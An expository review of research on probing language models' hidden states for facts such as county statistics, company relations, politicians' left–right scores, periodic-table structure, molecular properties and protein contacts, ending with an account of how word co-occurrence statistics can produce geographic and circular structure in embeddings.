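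Li and colleagues also found that bad answers are often easy to spot. When they asked for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities, the reply was "5" for 54 cities and "50" for 176. But asking directly works best when a figure is well known. GPT-4o's answers on average home values in 200 US cities had about a tenth of the error of guessing the overall average for every city, and far less error than any regression on traits.

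Researchers can also train the model to answer. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several language models, adjusting their weights on examples with known values, to write a score from 0.0 to 9.9 for a location. Coordinates alone worked badly because the models could not match them to places. Adding the address and the ten nearest named places, both from OpenStreetMap, multiplied GPT-3.5's performance by 3.3. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 reached a squared correlation of 0.87 for US home values and 0.55 for incomes. The best method that did not fine-tune a language model reached 0.59 and 0.22.

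The gain was much smaller for household wealth in developing countries, at 0.75 against 0.64 with 10,000 examples. Simpler methods already did well there, including one that averaged the nearest places with known values. Even so, GPT-3.5 reached 0.74 on US home values with only 100 examples. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the model the whole country's housing market, so most of the information must have come from its original training and from the place names in the prompt.

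### With few labels, and with none

The same reasoning applies to probes, which should need many labels if the labels supply most of the information. Buckmann and colleagues found that 25 labelled entities were enough for a probe to beat the model's text output on most statistics, by 5 points on average. For many statistics, accuracy stopped rising after a modest number of labels. A probe can learn from 25 counties that poor counties have more overdue mortgages, but it can learn almost nothing from them about which of the other 3,117 are poor.

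Buckmann and colleagues tried to estimate a statistic without any labels for it by training a small neural network on the other statistics in the same dataset. To estimate rents, for example, they trained the network on the hidden states for prompts about statistics such as income, population and unemployment, each paired with the true figure, and then gave it the hidden states for prompts about rent. This should have worked if models encoded "a high value of whatever the prompt asks about" in the same way for every statistic, but it did worse than the text output most of the time. Training on unemployment in the UK and the EU to estimate unemployment in the US also did worse than the text output on average, sometimes by a wide margin. A probe therefore has to learn how to extract each statistic separately, and sometimes separately for each country, because the hidden states don't hold the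 estimates in a common format.

They then trained the network on the model's own written answers about rent, treated as true values, along with the real figures for the other statistics. The network's estimates were now better than the written answers in almost every case, by 7.2 points on average, although it had never seen a true rent.

The invented example below shows how a network can be more accurate than the answers it learns from. Six counties are in order of their true rate of overdue mortgages, and one number in the hidden state rises with that rate. The model's written answers are crude, and those for C and D are in the wrong order.

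| County | Number in hidden state | Written answer | Estimate from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| B | 2 | 2% | 2.2% |
| C | 3 | 3% | 2.4% |
| D | 4 | 2% | 2.6% |
| E | 5 | 3% | 2.8% |
| F | 6 | 3% | 3.0% |

The answers have a rank correlation of 0.68 with the truth. A straight line fitted to them can't follow their individual errors, so it captures only the general rise, and its estimates have a rank correlation of 1. In a real model the errors won't cancel as completely. If Llama wrongly gave all coastal counties high arrears, the network would learn that error too. Buckmann and colleagues also stopped the training early, because networks tend to learn the real pattern in noisy data before they memorize the noise.

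This result is harder to attribute to labels than the ordinary probe's lead, since the only information about rents came from the model. But the network trained on the true income, unemployment and other statistics of the same counties whose rents it then estimated. If it learned that Orange County ranks high on most measures, some of the improvement came from official statistics and not from Llama. Training on the written answers alone, or testing on counties new to the network, would separate these effects.

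### Missing figures and smaller areas

Statistical offices often lack a figure for some places, and standard methods estimate it from the figures that are available. Buckmann and colleagues simulated such gaps by hiding between a tenth and a half of the values for one, two or five statistics at a time. They filled the gaps with three standard methods, with and without 25 numbers summarizing the model's hidden state for the place's name and the year. Adding these numbers consistently improved the estimates in all five datasets, and reduced the error for counties by the 14% mentioned above.

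This comparison is stricter than the one with the text output, because both versions had the same labels and the same other statistics. The hidden state added information beyond a county's income, population and unemployment. But part of the 14% may just reflect knowing that a county is in Mississippi, for example. The prompt names the state, while the standard methods used only the numerical columns, which don't include it. The gaps were also spread at random, so most of a county's neighbors still had their figures, and knowing the state could help estimate the missing ones.

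Other statistics exist only for large areas. To test whether a probe could estimate them for smaller ones, Buckmann and colleagues fitted it to figures for the 50 states and Washington, DC, and then applied it to the model's hidden states for counties. On most statistics, the probe ranked the counties better than the model's text output did, and it also did better than giving every county its state's figure. In Germany, where they went from 38 larger districts to 401 smaller ones, giving each smaller district the larger one's figure worked well on many statistics, evidently because German districts resemble their neighbors more than American counties do.

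Population was the exception in the US. The probe ranked counties by population worse than chance would, even though Llama's written answers on population were excellent. Buckmann and colleagues do not explain the probe's result. The reason may be partly that population is the only one of the nine county statistics that is a total. An unemployment rate means the same thing for a state as for a county, so whatever marks a state with high unemployment may well mark a county too. That need not hold for population. Texas, for example, has more people than almost any other state but also has many nearly empty counties. The probe also had only 51 examples to learn from.

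### Names, filings and news

For most of the company statistics, a prompt with only the company's name and the year worked as well as one that also named the statistic, though naming the statistic had helped with the regions. Once the model has processed a listed company's name, its hidden state already reflects the company's size and, less precisely, its profitability.

Most research on language models and companies starts with a document. The model converts a company's annual report or press coverage into a vector, and researchers compare companies by how close their vectors are. Such a vector may reflect only the document's contents, so this research is good evidence that language models can condense a description into something economically useful, but weak evidence about what they absorbed in training.

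In *Company Similarity using Large Language Models*, Vamvourellis, Desai and colleagues (2023) used language models to convert the business descriptions in 2,590 US annual reports for 2022 into vectors. They then measured how closely each company's daily share returns moved with those of the company with the nearest vector. The average correlation was 0.47 for the best models, against 0.41 for companies in the same industry and 0.36 for those in the same broad sector. Choosing only the closest company is bound to raise the correlation, since an industry also includes less similar companies, but the ten nearest still averaged 0.43. A model with a few hundred million parameters did as well as Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. The far larger model should have had an advantage if knowledge from training mattered much, so the descriptions probably supplied most of the information.

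Descriptions can also make unrelated companies look similar. *CrossAlpha* (2026), a benchmark for comparing companies across national stock markets, reports that summaries written in the same business style pull the companies' vectors together, so it removes the component the vectors share before measuring similarity.

*Economic Representations* (Sarkar, 2024) derives vectors for 11,287 companies from 4.5 million news articles. Ordinary language models are trained on text written with hindsight, so Sarkar trained new ones on historical newspapers in date order and could use a version trained on nothing later than the period under study. Further training pulled articles about the same company together and pushed articles about different companies apart. Averaging the vectors of a company's articles from one year gave a single vector for that company. The closer two companies' vectors were,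 the more their share prices moved together and the more often they had a financial analyst in common. Regressions on the vectors explained 26% of the variation in how highly investors valued companies relative to their book value, measured on companies left out of the fitting, compared with 12% for a division into 48 industries. The vectors describe how the press wrote about a company at the time, and Sarkar interprets them as a measure of how investors saw it, which could differ from what its business was like.

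Industry labels are a weak benchmark, though. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Is All the Information in the Price?*, sorted the companies in the S&P 500 index into 11 groups in several ways, and used each group's average return to predict its members' daily returns over the following week. The best of seven groupings based on the vectors of recent headlines had an error only 1.4% lower than the 11 official sectors, and three of the seven did slightly worse than the sectors. Grouping companies by how their shares had recently moved together cut the error by 15.9%. These results are compatible with those of Vamvourellis and colleagues, who relied on fine distinctions between vectors that are lost when companies are sorted into 11 groups. But past prices appear to contain much more information than headlines about which shares will move together.

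A document's vector can combine the document's content with information about the company from the model's training data. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) splits the vectors of Dow Jones headlines into event type, company identity and a remainder. Companies with similar identity components also had similar operations and risks, in some respects more so than companies in the same industry. Vectors from Llama-2 predicted share returns better than those from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, and the advantage lay mainly in the identity component and in each company's past coverage. The advantage had largely disappeared by the date Llama-2's training data ends, so it may have come from training data that covered how the companies fared after the headlines appeared.

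### Suppliers and competitors

Relations between particular companies are a harder test than similarity, because resemblance doesn't show who supplies whom. An airline buys its engines from a company it hardly resembles, not from another airline. *InterCorpRel-LLM* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) took 1,954 recorded supply links between US companies and the same number of random pairs, and asked language models whether one company supplied the other. The prompt gave both companies' names, locations, business descriptions and known trading partners.

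Without any training for the task, GPT-5 was right 55% of the time, GPT-4o 58% and DeepSeek-V3.1 54%. Always answering no would score 50%. The much smaller and older Vicuna-7B was right 74% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that models that only read text lack the structure they need. They added a component that translates the network of known links into a form Vicuna can read, and trained only that component. Vicuna was then right 80% of the time, or 83% when the prompt also stated each company's industry.

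The published scores are also consistent with GPT-5 saying yes only when it had firm evidence that a contract existed. Sun and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share of real links that a model finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct. GPT-5's was only 0.19. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it said yes to roughly one real link in ten and almost never to a random pair. Vicuna-7B's scores imply that it said yes to about nine real links in ten and four random pairs in ten. Yes-or-no answers don't show whether GPT-5 considered the real links more likely than the random pairs. Asking for a probability, or fitting a probe, would have shown this.

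Sun and colleagues tested only Vicuna and their own model on identifying competitors, using 2,000 real pairs and 2,000 random ones. Vicuna-7B was right 73% of the time and the larger Vicuna-13B 59%. Their own model, which had trained on supply links and industries but never on competitors, reached 79%. Random pairs make the task fairly easy, since a bank and a mining company are plainly not rivals. Telling real competitors from other companies in the same industry would be harder. All of these models were also given the companies' descriptions, so the results show what the models can infer from that text. They don't show whether the hidden state for a company's name alone encodes its suppliers and rivals, as it does its size.

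## What has been decoded about people, chemical elements and proteins

Political scientists estimate a politician's position between left and right from votes because, unlike most of the facts considered so far, it has no official figure. It is the best-studied property of people in this field, apart from historical figures' years of death, which any biography states.

### Legislators on a left–right scale

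The standard scale for the US Congress is DW-NOMINATE. It uses only roll-call votes, for which the record shows how each member voted. The method gives every legislator a position on a line, and does the same for the "yes" and "no" outcomes of every vote. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer outcome, but not always. If $d_{\text{yes}}$ and $d_{\text{no}}$ are a legislator's suitably scaled distances from the two outcomes, then in one dimension

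$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\beta\left[e^{-d_{\text{yes}}^2/2} - e^{-d_{\text{no}}^2/2}\right]\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ sets how predictable votes are. Fitting the model means finding the positions that best reproduce the actual votes. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The scale measures whom a person votes with, which is not quite the same as what the person believes. Voteview, which publishes the scores, discusses Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats who sometimes voted with nearly every Republican against their own party. The method counted these as conservative votes and shifted the four members' scores in that direction.

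Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a probe could recover these scores for the 552 people, including the president, who had one in the Congress of 2019 to 2021. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician, without mentioning a party or state, and began the reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The probes used the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. For each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B, Kim and colleagues fitted a separate ridge regression on a random half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

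The best single head reached a rank correlation of 0.85 in Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, and 0.86 in Vicuna-7B. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Nonlinear probes did no better overall. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

### Would party membership do as well?

Kim and colleagues did not compare their probes with the party label alone, which would be a hard baseline to beat. According to a Pew Research Center analysis reported in MPR News' *There's more to America's polarization than elections* (2014), the two parties' voting positions no longer overlapped by 2014. If every Democrat is to the left of every Republican and a share $p$ of the members are Democrats, the party label has a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$ with the true scores. For two parties of equal size, that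 is 0.87, about the same as the probes' correlation.

The party label might do even better on $R^2$. If the party averages were −0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, the label would explain 90% of the variance, compared with 82% to 83% for the best heads.

However, the probes' rank correlations do suggest that they pick up more than party. A label gives all Democrats the same value, while a probe gives each of them a different one, and it loses accuracy if those differences are random. With two equal parties that the probe separates perfectly, its rank correlation is

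$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

where $r$ is the average rank correlation within a party. A probe that recognized only party would therefore score 0.75. To score 0.85 it would need an $r$ of 0.4, and to score 0.885, the best result in the study, it would need 0.54. So the heads probably contain some information about who is moderate and who is extreme. Part of it could simply be the politician's home state, since a Republican from Alabama is likely to vote more conservatively than one from Maine. Reporting the correlation separately for each party, next to a baseline that knows the state, would show how much is left.

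A Brown University thesis by Nourji (2026), *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added two variations. In one, the prompt asked the model only to reverse the letters of the politician's name. The other used the names of 695 members of the European Parliament, whose scores come from a similar analysis of votes. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head.

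| Names and prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress 2019–2021, political statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Three Congresses 1999–2005, political statement | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Congress 2019–2021, reverse the letters | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| European Parliament 1999–2004, political statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The name therefore produces much of the signal, whatever the task. The scores on the letter-reversal task are close to what a probe would get from party alone, although a mixture of mistakes about party and finer knowledge could produce the same scores. American politicians from the same years as the Europeans were nearly as easy to place as recent ones, so the earlier period doesn't explain the lower European scores. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, and that Europe's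 left–right divide may not match the American one. Nourji also calls for analyses that control for party and country.

### From politicians to news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models may have memorized them. To address this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had fitted on politicians, unchanged, to prompts naming 400 American news outlets. They compared the probes' predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge each outlet's articles. The rank correlations were 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna.

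A memorized score for Senator Susan Collins would be no help in placing Fox News. The probes must have found something that politicians and outlets have in common, which is good evidence against simple recall of the scores. But this could be no more than an association with one of the two parties. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B does encode party in an easily readable form. A probe on its hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 93% of the time. (In that experiment, the tweets themselves could give the party away.)

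The probes trained on American politicians were less successful with 411 political parties around the world. For Llama-2, the overall rank correlation was 0.53. It was above 0.84 within each of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some other countries. The left–right direction found by these probes therefore works best for countries whose politics the model's training text probably covered in English.

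### The periodic table

Unlike politicians, chemical elements have exact properties that are listed in textbooks. In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) studied how three Llama models represent the first 50 elements. They probed for atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons), group (the element's column in the periodic table) and period (its row). They left out the heavier elements because the smallest model sometimes got facts about them wrong.

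For each element and property, Lei and Cooper wrote 11 unfinished sentences, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the last token. Probes in the middle layers already recovered the numerical properties well. When the probes had to identify an element's exact group instead of approximating a number, accuracy was about 60% in the middle layers and almost 100% at the end of the model, and most of the middle-layer errors were near misses. Probes could also recover a property from a sentence about a different property, or from the element's name before the sentence had mentioned any property.

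These scores may be somewhat inflated. Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation, but they do not state in the main text whether they kept all 11 sentences about an element in the same fold. If they did not, a probe could learn aluminum's label from the training sentences and return it for the test sentences. Even a perfect test on these properties could not distinguish inference from recall, because they are all standard reference data. Lei and Cooper deliberately studied only facts that the models reliably get right.

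They add evidence about how the facts are arranged. A printed periodic table has 18 columns and puts argon in the last and the next element, potassium, in the first, at the opposite edge. Winding the sequence of elements into a spiral puts the two next to each other. Lei and Cooper gave each element an angle $\theta = 2\pi g/18$, where $g$ is its group, and used its atomic number $r$ as the height. They described one spiral of constant width, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, r)$, and another that widens as it rises, with coordinates $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, r)$.

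To test a shape, they left out one element and fitted a linear map from the other 49 elements' hidden states, reduced to 30 principal components, to those elements' positions on the shape. They then inverted the map to calculate a hidden state for the missing element from its position. They inserted this state at layer 20 of Llama-3.1 70B, at the last word of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and let the model continue the text. The table, from an earlier version of the study, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, compares the model's numbers with the true atomic numbers.

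| Shape | Answers within 2 of the truth | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Flat axes for atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Circle of groups, with period as height | 60% | 0.51 |
| Line with atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral of constant width with angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
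| Widening spiral, prompts about ordinary numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

Shuffling the angles cut the success rate from 70% to 20%, so the groups matter. Treating the groups as a circle also worked better than laying them out along a line. A circle puts group 18 next to group 1, which would not be expected if the model had stored only the group numbers 1 to 18.

But the case for a spiral depends on the choice of score. The plain line did best on $R^2$. Its answers were less often very close, but evidently also less often far off. The samples are also small, with each element accounting for two percentage points, and the spiral with ordinary numbers still got 48% of answers nearly right. The simplest rival explanation is that the hidden state holds two textbook facts, the atomic number and the chemical family, which form a spiral when a researcher plots the family as an angle. Lei and Cooper warn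 that testing shapes chosen in advance may oversimplify what the models do.

### Molecules

Millions of molecules are too obscure for any textbook, so they could provide a much better test, but there is little evidence so far from general language models. For *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) wrote 1,000 molecules in nine notations and fitted ridge regressions to the hidden states of Qwen3-4B at the 24th of its 36 layers. In SMILES, a common notation, the amino acid alanine is CC(N)C(=O)O. The targets were molecular weight, polar surface area (roughly, the surface area belonging to atoms such as oxygen and nitrogen) and logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water.

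All three can be computed from the formula, and Raja and colleagues used software to do so because the model might have memorized published values. However, public databases such as PubChem also list computed weights and surface areas for a great many molecules. The more serious problem is that the prompt includes the formula, and each target is close to a weighted count of its atoms. A regression on the counts of the letters C, N and O would therefore do fairly well, and a probe would have to beat it before its score indicated any knowledge of chemistry.

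The best probe scores came from MolJSON, a notation that appeared after Qwen3-4B was released, so the model can't have memorized molecules written in it. But MolJSON lists every atom separately, which makes the length of the text alone a good guide to the molecule's weight.

On logP and surface area, the model's written answers had much higher rank correlations with the true values than the probes did. Buckmann and colleagues found the opposite for most county statistics. The difference makes sense if the model works out the answer as it writes, because it can add up the contributions of atoms in a formula but can't calculate Orange County's rate of overdue mortgages from the county's name.

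The model also does not appear to convert the notations into a shared representation of the molecule. Raja and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by notation. In one test of counting the sites where a molecule can form hydrogen bonds, Qwen3-4B was right 30% of the time when given SMILES and 79% when given CML, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on form in MolFormer-XL, which was trained only on chemical notation. Writing a molecule's atoms in an unusual but valid order changed the model's hidden states more than making the formula invalid did.

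Properties that chemists have to measure, such as toxicity or solubility, would be a closer equivalent of the county statistics. Raja and colleagues left them out, partly because the standard datasets are probably in the models' training data. That concern is well founded, since *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) is about leading models retrieving molecular properties down to the individual digit. A convincing test would give the model only the name of a molecule with no published measurement, and compare the probe with a regression on the parts of the name.

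### Protein contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up touching. Biologists call such a pair a contact. The list of contacts largely determines the protein's shape.

Protein language models train only on these strings, usually by predicting hidden letters from the rest. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer this way on 86 billion amino acids. Linear readouts of its hidden states recovered information about the proteins' folded structure, including which amino acids are in contact.

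In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues trained a probe to predict contacts between positions in a protein from how strongly each attention head linked them. The probe had one weight per head, and they fitted it on just 20 proteins with known structures. With this probe, the largest model predicted the contacts of other proteins better than a leading method that analyzes each protein's relatives separately. Such a small set of weights and examples can't supply the contact maps of unrelated proteins, so most of the information must have come from the language model.

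In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) later trained models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that larger models predicted contacts better. They also added a component that outputs the position of every atom, but it was trained on known structures, so its predictions are not evidence of what a model can learn from sequences alone.

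Contacts between amino acids in a protein are the clearest case of a target that is missing from the training data. A county's unemployment rate may well be on a web page in a language model's training data, but a string of amino acids has no way to express that position 12 touches position 85, so a model trained on such strings can't be repeating a stated fact. The sequences do imply the contact, and biologists understand how. If a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, the pair may no longer fit together, and a matching change in the other can repair the damage. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. General language models have no guarantee that their training text implies the target in this way, because nothing forces the text about a county to vary with its mortgage arrears.

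Biologists used this signal before protein language models existed. They lined up related sequences and fitted a model of the form

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(s_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(s_i, s_j)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, $h_i$ measures how common each amino acid is there, and $J_{ij}$ measures which pairs occur together at positions $i$ and $j$ more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Positions with large values of $J_{ij}$ are probably in contact. One complication is that positions can also vary together just because some of the proteins share a recent ancestor. Models that read whole sets of aligned sequences pick up this family history as well, as *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) reports. That is another fact that no single sequence states.

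In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) investigated how the model from Lin and colleagues finds contacts. They changed the amino acid at one position to each of the 20 possibilities and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position. Repeating this for every position gives a table with the same form as $J_{ij}$, and its large entries also indicate contacts. They concluded that the model stores statistics of positions that evolve together, much as the older methods do.

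The researchers then hid parts of the sequence to test which parts were necessary for the model to find a contact. It did best when short stretches of the chain around the positions involved were left visible. This suggests that the model has stored pairs of short patterns that tend to touch, and recognizes them when they appear. A simulation of folding would instead calculate the forces between atoms, and the rest of the chain would matter because it competes for the same space.

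The study began after structure predictors built on protein language models gave some isoforms physically implausible shapes. These isoforms are shortened versions of a protein, with a section of the chain missing. A model that only recognizes familiar pairs of patterns could make this error, because the remaining pairs are still present when the piece that held the structure together is gone. Accurate predictions for isoforms, or for proteins with no known relatives, would be better evidence that a model had learned some physics than accurate contact predictions in a well-documented family.

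## The case that word statistics explain the findings

The protein models appear to find contacts from statistics on which positions vary together, without simulating how a chain folds. Barenholtz suggests that language models may locate cities in a similar way. Texts about Lyon and Grenoble mention the same language, government and mountains, and texts about one city often mention the other. Texts about Lima share much less of this vocabulary. The hidden states for the two French cities will therefore be more similar to each other than to those for Lima. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled places can learn to convert these similarities into latitudes and longitudes, even if the network contains no map.

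The same reasoning applies to dates, because texts about people who lived in the same century mention that century's wars, titles and inventions. It also explains why a probe works on names that were not in its training set, because the name of a new French town still appears near the same kinds of words as the French towns the probe was trained on.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that a probe could be relying on, using GloVe, a widely used set of static word embeddings. For 15,923 common words, leaving out country names and other geographic terms, Barenholtz measured how similar each word's vector was to the vectors of 33,500 place names, and correlated this similarity with the places' coordinates. Places farther east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and places farther west to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. Southern places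 were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". The strongest correlations reached about 0.45. No single word gives a location, but a probe can add up weak hints from hundreds of them. (These are the most extreme correlations in the whole vocabulary, and some make no obvious sense. "Xerox" and "theorem" go with the north.)

### One vector per word

The idea that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings is much older than language models. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Linguists call this idea the distributional hypothesis.

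Static word embeddings use word statistics to give each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Latent semantic analysis, one of the older methods, counts how often each word appears in each paragraph or article, then compresses the table to a few hundred numbers per word. Word2vec adjusts each word's vector to predict the words nearby, and GloVe fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. All three give "bank" the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money, and a name of several words usually gets the average of their vectors.

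Static embeddings are a useful test because they are crude. No network has processed the name in context, so whatever a probe reads from them must come from which words occur near each other in text, and from the probe's labels. A language model can track much richer associations, so it could do better than static embeddings even if word statistics explain the findings.

### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

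Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a rough map of the United States from newspaper text alone. They applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and calculated how similar the vectors of 50 large cities were. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. The cities' positions on this plane correlated with their real positions at 0.53, 0.28 and 0.43 for the three newspapers, respectively.

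These correlations are modest, with squares between 0.08 and 0.28. But the geography cannot have come from labels, as it could have with the French villages, because the method used no labels. The method also could not distinguish north from south, so the map could have come out upside down. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, their average guesses correlated at 0.83 with the true latitudes and 0.81 with the true longitudes, well above any of the newspaper correlations.

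Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, so the pattern does not depend on the newspaper format.

Later researchers added labels, which made the method what is now called a probe. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted regressions from word2vec vectors to hundreds of facts about countries, then tested them on held-out countries. They scored each attribute by the gap between predicted and true rank, as a fraction of the list's length.

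| Attribute of a country | Error in rank, word2vec | Error in rank, guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per capita | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Static word vectors fail to predict countries' ISO codes, which are nearly arbitrary numbers that countries receive in roughly alphabetical order and which don't affect how anyone writes about a country. Calling codes look just as arbitrary, but those starting with 2 are mostly African and those starting with 4 belong to western and northern Europe, so a regression can predict them from location. Gupta and colleagues point out that a sentence stating Spain's ISO code would barely help predict it, because a static vector sums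 up a word's typical contexts and can't easily store a particular value. So if static vectors can predict a figure, it is probably because the figure affects how people write about the place, rather than because the vectors stored a value stated in the text.

In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted linear maps from several kinds of word vectors to the positions of 124 cities and tested them on 316 others. The average error ranged from 1,437 to 3,776 kilometers, compared with about 10,000 for cities placed at random. Latent semantic analysis did best, and it was the only method that counted words over whole Wikipedia articles. On the map it predicted, a city's ten nearest neighbors included about four of its true ten nearest. Many of the worst errors occurred because a city shares its name with a better-known person, as Kobe does with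 the basketball player Kobe Bryant and Bismarck, North Dakota, does with the German chancellor. However, the training cities were spread evenly across the globe, so most test cities had training cities in the same region.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared static word vectors with language models by training probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities. Each probe was scored by how much lower its error was than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, word2vec reduced the error by 50%, while the language models ranged from 36% for GPT-2 to 56% for the larger of two BERT models, the only one to beat word2vec. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec beat all the language models. The paper conjectures that facts such as the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö, repeated in thousands of variations, could let a model build a fairly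 detailed map from co-occurrence alone. Llama-2 has since clearly outperformed static vectors on the same kind of task, though Barenholtz attributes most of its lead to putting places in the right country.

Word statistics also carry information about people. In *Structural Regularities in Text-based Entity Vector Spaces*, Van Gysel, de Rijke and Kanoulas (2017) built vectors for members of a web standards body and for academics at a Dutch university from the documents associated with them. People in the same working group tended to cluster together, and academics with similar vectors had often written papers together. The output of one of their methods also reflected academic rank.

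### Why distance in the world becomes waves in the vectors

These experiments show that word counts contain geography, but not why it should come in a form that a linear probe can read. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from a single assumption. They start with a table that records, for every pair of words $i$ and $j$, how much more often the two occur near each other than chance would predict:

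$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, the best network converges to the right-hand side.

Earlier work had shown that methods like word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one for each word, that only changes in scale when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda$, and eigenvectors with large eigenvalues account for most of the table. In the learned vectors, each word's coordinate along a direction is its value in the corresponding eigenvector, multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

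The argument assumes that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two things the words name. The entry for January and February, for example, should be about the same as the entry for November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

In an example with invented values, the four seasons form a ring, and the table's entries are 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones.

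$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves that fit a whole number of times around the ring. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.1. For the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), the neighbors cancel and leave 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The same wave shifted by one season, (0, 1, 0, −1), also has the eigenvalue 0.9. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), has 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1. Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ gives the coordinates:

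| Season | λ = 2.1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Summer | 0.72 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| Autumn | 0.72 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Winter | 0.72 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.16 |

The first column is the same for every season, so it drops out when researchers subtract the average. The middle two columns place the seasons in order around a circle with a radius of 0.67. The last column bends the circle slightly up and down, like the rim of a saddle. The method has no built-in assumption that seasons repeat, so the circle follows entirely from the sixteen numbers in the table.

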